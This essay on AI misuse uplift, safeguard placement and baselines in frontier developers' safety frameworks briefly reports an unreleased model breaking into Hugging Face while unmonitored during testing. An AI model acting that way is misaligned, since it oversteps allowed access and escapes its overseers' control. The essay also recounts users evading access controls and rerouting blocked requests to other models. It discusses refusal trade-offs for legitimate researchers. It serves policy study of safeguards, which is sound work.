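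Combined assessments also make it harder to compare fields. An Anthropic risk report treats the production of known chemical and biological weapons as a single threat. That may be sensible for deciding on safeguards, but testing the scarcity hypothesis would require knowing whether AI helps more in one field than in the other, which a single rating can't show.

In nuclear and radiological technology, the existence of a safeguard is also weak evidence of how much a model helps. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stronger protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company called this a precautionary decision, and a precaution can be wise without any evidence of uplift.

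Among government bodies, the AI Security Institute has published comparisons of people with and without AI for virology plans and, through RAND, for hacking. Neither comparison covers chemistry or nuclear technology. Governments may hold classified results, but outsiders can't use them to test a hypothesis.

The history of nuclear weapons programmes suggests that a model would add little to a novice's chance of completing a weapon, because obtaining fissile material would still be an obstacle. Radiological technology needs its own evidence, since an argument about designing and building a nuclear weapon doesn't automatically apply to it.

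### What real misusers asked for

For missiles, the most detailed public evidence comes from user accounts that an AI developer has banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while working on guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into use.

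Across the four weapons development cases, users already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. They mostly wanted software, along with technical documents and proposals. Programming is widely taught, so this would be surprising if people turned to AI mainly for knowledge that is hard to find. It fits the idea that AI helps most with work a computer can run and test, but it also fits the simpler explanation that even a weapons programme has a lot of routine office work.

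The users in the five biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. They asked for help with grant applications, study design, data analysis and progress reports. In one case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had provided limited, mostly clerical uplift because the company's safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models. In another, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. These users could already read the specialist literature, so the cases provide almost no evidence about novices.

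The hacking cases involved a wider range of people, including suspected state groups, criminals and a politically motivated hacker with stolen access. Anthropic argues that individuals can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It also says that AI makes obscure computer systems understandable to attackers, so their obscurity no longer protects them. This would somewhat support the scarcity hypothesis within a well-taught field, since an unusual system may have a manual but no tutorial. But Anthropic doesn't compare attacks on obscure systems with attacks on common ones.

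The company tries to judge uplift, which it describes as the additional harm caused with AI, by its speed, scale and depth. Its investigators estimate what would have happened without AI, rather than comparing these cases with similar people who had no AI.

Anthropic also says that it picked the "most notable and novel" activity and that the cases aren't typical, so they can't reliably show whether novices or experts gained more. If a thousand novices asked a model for help and made no progress, while ten experts used it to finish something alarming, a collection of notable cases would contain only the experts. It would also miss anyone who used another company's model or hid their purpose well enough to avoid detection.

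For the same reason, a category's absence from a list of misuse areas proves little. Anthropic's seven areas include biology and conventional weapons, but not chemical or nuclear weapons. Perhaps few people tried to misuse AI for those, or the safeguards stopped them early, or Anthropic chose not to publish what it found.

Banning someone from one company's AI models doesn't show what they could do without AI, because they may switch to another company's. After Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests from one research platform, its developer began sending those requests to a competitor's model.

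## Where to put safeguards when public baselines differ

If AI helps novices most in fields with little public teaching material, developers should restrict a model's answers most strictly in the hazardous fields that are hardest to learn. If a model's help depends on what people have written, it makes more sense to control its training text, and perhaps what researchers publish. If the main obstacles are skill and materials, the best safeguard may be for suppliers to screen orders, since an attacker has to pass that check no matter who gave the advice.

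A developer could follow all of this advice at once, but because money, staff and the patience of legitimate users are limited, it may have to choose which fields to protect first. Ranking fields by uplift alone would often put the wrong field first, because uplift is only one of several factors that determine how much harm a safeguard prevents.

### How the main safeguards work

Refusals and classifiers control a model's answers. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, separate programs that check the conversation and block it if they detect a hazardous subject. In RAND's hacking trial, models refused requests from half of the AI users. But Anthropic concluded from its cases of biological misuse that some state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls", as quoted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and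 Owens, 2026).

Most of a classifier's mistakes affect honest people, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one biology conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 10,000 innocent ones, or roughly 105 innocent for each malicious one caught.

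Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's newest monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. That system looks for misbehaviour by models during training and testing, so a classifier for customers' conversations might add more or less.

Developers can also leave hazardous text out of a model's training data. With this filtering, O'Brien and colleagues' models scored no better than chance on hazardous topics, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score fell by only about a tenth. Filtering has the great advantage that it can protect a model whose weights anyone can download, whereas people who have the weights may be able to strip out refusals and skip the classifiers. But filtering removes the knowledge for every user, so a vaccine researcher loses the same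 help as an attacker, along with any related science the filter removed.

Controlling publication would go further. If models can explain difficult papers to beginners, editors could no longer rely on a paper's difficulty to limit misuse. But scientists can't check or build on results they never see, and there is little evidence that withholding papers reduces misuse.

Vetted access gives trusted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows exemptions from its classifiers. Anthropic says that verifying users will require "account and institutional signals" and stored records of what they do. But an institution's name doesn't prove good intentions. The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and the company could not establish what they intended.

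Vetting may also exclude the legitimate users who would gain most. For example, a student at a small college might take up a subject that nobody there teaches. A model could help her a great deal because she has no mentor or textbook, but she also has no well-known laboratory to vouch for her. A specialist at a famous institute would pass the checks easily but needs the model least. The scarcity hypothesis implies that strict limits in thinly taught fields most harm people like this student.

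DNA-order screening works outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against a list of dangerous sequences before filling it. The check applies to every customer, including those who never used AI, and is presumably a small burden for most of them. It has gaps, however. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a test in which screening tools did not reliably catch variants that researchers had designed with software. The researchers then patched the gap. The test measured how well the tools recognise sequences, not how many attackers they stop or deter.

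The safeguards fail in different circumstances:

| Safeguard | Works if anyone can download the model? | Works if the user learns elsewhere? | Can exempt trusted users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Poorly | No | Yes |
| Leaving out training text | Yes, until someone supplies the text or retrains the model | No | Only by offering a second model |
| Vetted access | No | No | Yes |
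| DNA-order screening | Yes | Yes | Yes, after checks on the customer |

Only DNA-order screening still works when the advice comes from somewhere else, which is the main advantage of controlling materials and services. But it doesn't protect against hacking.

The right safeguard also depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's article summarises an August report in which RAND analysts sorted potential biological attackers into six types. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone person with little training, but it mostly wouldn't stop a state programme, which other governments would have to deter. The analysts propose nine overlapping defences. Several would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. The analysts considered only events at least about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, so their advice may not suit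 smaller attacks, which more people could attempt.

### Why the field with more uplift can rank lower

The value of a safeguard in a particular field is roughly

harm prevented = attempts × uplift × chance of getting past other obstacles × severity × share of AI-assisted attempts the safeguard stops

Uplift here means the increase in a person's chance of knowing enough, because the formula counts the other obstacles separately. (A trial that takes people through a whole project already includes some of those obstacles, and multiplying by them again would count them twice.)

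Here are two unnamed fields with invented figures:

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching material | Scarce | Plentiful |
| Attempts a year | 10 | 200 |
| Uplift | 30 points | 5 points |
| Chance of getting past other obstacles | 2% | 20% |
| Harm from each success (arbitrary units) | 100 | 10 |
| Share of attempts the safeguard stops | 50% | 50% |
| Harm prevented a year | 3 | 10 |

The safeguard prevents over three times as much harm in field B as in field A, even though the uplift in field A is six times as large and each success there does ten times as much harm. This is because more people try in field B, and more of them can get the other things they need.

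Suppose, though, that people in field B can easily switch to a downloaded model, so the safeguard stops only 10% of them. It then prevents 2 units of harm, and field A comes first. Field A would also come first if 40 people a year made attempts in it instead of 10. A guess about the number of attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so even a precise measurement of uplift may not settle which field comes first.

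AI may also change how many people try. According to ScholarPeer's summary, the RAND analysts think AI could lower the motivational barriers to biological weapons as well as the technical ones. If AI makes a seemingly hopeless project look possible, uplift and attempts will rise together, and a calculation that assumes a fixed number of attempts will underestimate the harm. This effect could be largest in fields that are not widely taught, where novices now give up earliest. But few people may try if those fields are little known.

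The formula also leaves out what legitimate users lose when a safeguard blocks them. Suppose AI raises the success rate of attackers and honest learners by the same amount. That amount multiplies both the harm a safeguard prevents and the benefit it takes away, so it cancels out when we compare the two. A large uplift makes the decision more important, but it isn't by itself a reason to block. The decision depends more on how many honest users there are for each attacker, how much good or harm each could do, and how well the safeguard tells them apart. Uplift would be a reason to block only if attackers gained more than honest learners, perhaps because attackers can't ask a teacher or a forum for help.

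Companies already consider some of these factors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, lists the areas that OpenAI tracks most closely. OpenAI took nuclear and radiological risks off that list and made them a subject for further research, explaining that people would still need classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment to make a nuclear weapon. This reasoning applies the constraint view to a field where each success could be catastrophic.

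OpenAI groups biological and chemical risks in one category. It prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, then uses the results as an indicator for both fields. This saves effort, but if uplift depends on how well people can learn a field without AI, results in one field may be a poor guide to the other.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider how often people have tried to misuse models with similar abilities when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A low count is reassuring only if Google would have noticed the attempts, and a skilled attacker in an obscure field may be hard to notice.

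### One model and four baselines

A ranking of fields can also become outdated without any change in the model, because the baseline moves.

One reason is that people are asking fewer questions in public. *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that new questions on the best-known forum for programmers are down 99% from their 2014 peak. In January, PPC Land reported that monthly questions had fallen below 50,000. A further thirtyfold fall by July is so steep that the two figures may not count the same thing, but the number of questions has clearly declined.

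AI isn't the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline. The decline began before ChatGPT's launch and sped up afterward, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* Newcomers had also long complained about how the forum treated them. In a sample of 968 posts by new users mentioned by PPC Land, 49% were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. But programmers still asked more than 1.3 million questions a year through 2022, so unfriendly moderation can't easily explain the collapse since then.

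The old answers are still online, so a beginner with a common problem in an old programming language has lost little. But someone learning a tool released this year may find that nobody has asked about it in public. If the same happens on other forums, new subjects will have few public explanations for longer, and people will depend more on AI to learn them.

Search engines shift the baseline in the opposite direction. Trials have to keep AI summaries away from their internet-only groups, but outside a trial, a person searching the web may get an AI answer without asking for one.

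Models with downloadable weights also raise the baseline, because they trail the best closed models by only months. The downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at exploiting software flaws than its predecessor, and the attackers described by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already use cheap open models. A closed model therefore adds less to attackers' hacking abilities than it would have a year ago, even if it is much better than its predecessor.

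The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. In an invented example, 40% of beginners who use the new model succeed in binding a book by hand.

| Comparison group | Success without the new model | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The internet of 2021 | 20% | 20 points |
| Today's internet with AI blocked and fewer active forums | 15% | 25 points |
| Today's internet with AI answers in search results | 28% | 12 points |
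| Last year's best model | 36% | 4 points |

All four figures could be correct. The last one measures how much difference a company's release would make this year. But if a new model adds four points every year, success rises from 20% to 40% in five years, while no annual comparison shows more than four points. A company that had promised to act on an uplift of 10 points would never act, even though the third model would already be 12 points above the 2021 baseline.

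Competition can hide the increase in the same way. If two companies release equally good models in the same week, each can truthfully say that people could have used the other one. Each release then seems to add nothing, even though together they have added a lot.

A fixed baseline prevents this, but it gets harder to measure over time. Researchers can block AI on today's internet, but they can't give participants the internet of 2021. If forums have emptied since then, the comparison group will do worse than it would have in 2021. In the table, that would raise the measured uplift from 20 points to 25. Using saved copies of old forums and repeating tasks from old trials would help, though new participants may be used to learning with AI.

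### Baselines in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to have certain safeguards in place. Each framework uses a fixed baseline for at least one threshold, but not for all of them.

| Framework | Ability that triggers safeguards | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Helps people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
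| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | No year given |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional severe harm | No generative AI |

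OpenAI compares against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out, so later chatbots from any company can't raise the baseline. Google's wording has much the same effect without naming a year. Anthropic's 2023 baseline already includes early chatbots, but this probably makes little difference for biology, since RAND and OpenAI found little uplift in their trials of models from that time.

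Anthropic's threshold for new weapons comes closest to the scarcity hypothesis. It applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, and Anthropic suggests that the relevant specialists may number in the hundreds. However, a shortage of experts isn't the same as a shortage of teaching material. The threshold also assumes a well-funded team with recently trained scientists, so we can infer little from it about novices.

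OpenAI doesn't use 2021 as the baseline for everything. Its High threshold for cybersecurity, the lower of two levels, covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale hacking, but OpenAI doesn't specify when a bottleneck has to have existed. If last year's models removed most of those bottlenecks, a new model has fewer left to remove. OpenAI does mention 2021 as an example in its general test of whether a risk is "net new", but it uses that test to choose which areas to track.

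These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would revise the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. The company was still applying it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement. If the revision dropped the reference to 2021, the biological threshold could rise with each new model.

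Even when the threshold is fixed, rival models can affect the decision to release. Google may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. A model could therefore cross a threshold defined relative to a world without generative AI and still be released because similar models already exist.

OpenAI allows something similar under stricter conditions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. That last condition limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent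 one, because the two companies could take turns weakening their safeguards while OpenAI's stayed slightly stronger.

Anthropic uses "marginal risk" more narrowly than most researchers, to mean a model's risk compared with that of other AI systems. If this comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to what competitors' models already make possible. Using both baselines is sensible because the comparison with competitors shows how much a single company could reduce the danger by holding back, but a fixed baseline is needed to show how great that danger has become.

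### The hazard of a public list

Testing the scarcity hypothesis on dangerous fields would produce a table of how well the public can learn each field and how much AI helps. Officials could use it to decide where to concentrate safeguards, but attackers could also use it to find where a model would help them most and where few defenders were likely to be looking.

Safeguards can reveal the same information. If a model answers freely in most of chemistry but refuses everything in one area, a patient user can find that area. A report that redacts only one field's results has a similar problem. A developer who follows the scarcity view can hide the sensitive part by applying the same rules across a broader area, but this blocks many more legitimate users and does more damage to research.

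Companies have begun to set rules for sharing such findings privately. Anthropic says in its policy that, for new types of weapon, it will identify the most worrying routes to harm and share them with policymakers, along with advice on early detection and response. It may remove dangerous details from its public risk reports, but it says it will acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees are to see the unredacted final report.

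Outside reviewers can make this secrecy easier to trust. When Anthropic sends them a report, it may remove only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewers publish their opinion of the reasoning and the redactions without revealing what the company removed. Full external review is mandatory only when the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. A model could raise serious concerns about a rarely taught field well before it passes that threshold.

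Google says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. It may share its test designs, test results and plans for safeguards. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that it will consult US national security officials.

Private sharing also helps detect attackers whose activity looks harmless to any one organization. An AI company might see a few odd questions, and a DNA supplier might see one unusual order. ScholarPeer reports that the RAND analysts want companies, suppliers and government agencies to pool such warning signs. This would reduce customers' privacy, because some of the shared information would be about innocent people.

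Much of this still depends on AI companies choosing to consult officials. Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the US government to review new models itself. An official reviewer could compare results from several companies, making it easier to see whether uplift follows the same pattern in different models.

Researchers can test harmless crafts openly and report every score. For dangerous fields, they could publish the method and the overall relationship between teaching material and uplift, without naming the fields or saying how many points each one gained. Readers would learn whether the hypothesis holds, though they would have to trust someone else to check the ratings.

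### Acting before the trials are finished

Trials are slow, so a company that waits for proof of uplift may have no safeguards ready when it gets that proof. A post on METR's website, which gives its author's personal view, argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. The author thinks recent classifiers for chemical and biological risks probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Starting early also gives a company time to find weaknesses and reduce how often its models wrongly refuse scientific questions.

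OpenAI's experience this summer supports the argument, although it involved a model acting on its own rather than a person misusing one. During testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for about two weeks while it strengthened its defences and extended its monitoring.

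The opposing argument is that early safeguards restrict real research to prevent a harm that nobody has demonstrated. The Active Site trial found no significant uplift on its main measure, even though its AI users had models without the usual filters. A biologist who is refused an answer to an ordinary question might reasonably ask what evidence justifies the refusal. Thinly taught fields are not an obvious exception, because the evidence for larger uplift there is mostly indirect and researchers in those fields may have no other source of help.

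This objection is stronger against using safeguards early than against building them early. The METR piece distinguishes between when a company should start developing a safeguard and when the safeguard needs to work reliably. A company can build a classifier and run it for a while without blocking any conversations, recording which ones it would have blocked. That would show how often it wrongly flags scientists, with little disruption to their work. It wouldn't show how attackers would adapt, since they would have nothing to get around, and the records would need protection.

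The author also suggests running detailed trials about twice a year and using quicker tests between them. If a trial showed that a model needed stronger safeguards, the company could tighten them then, and the preceding few months of somewhat higher risk might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely. This works only if the company can still control the model, so any trial that matters to a decision to publish the weights has to come before the release.
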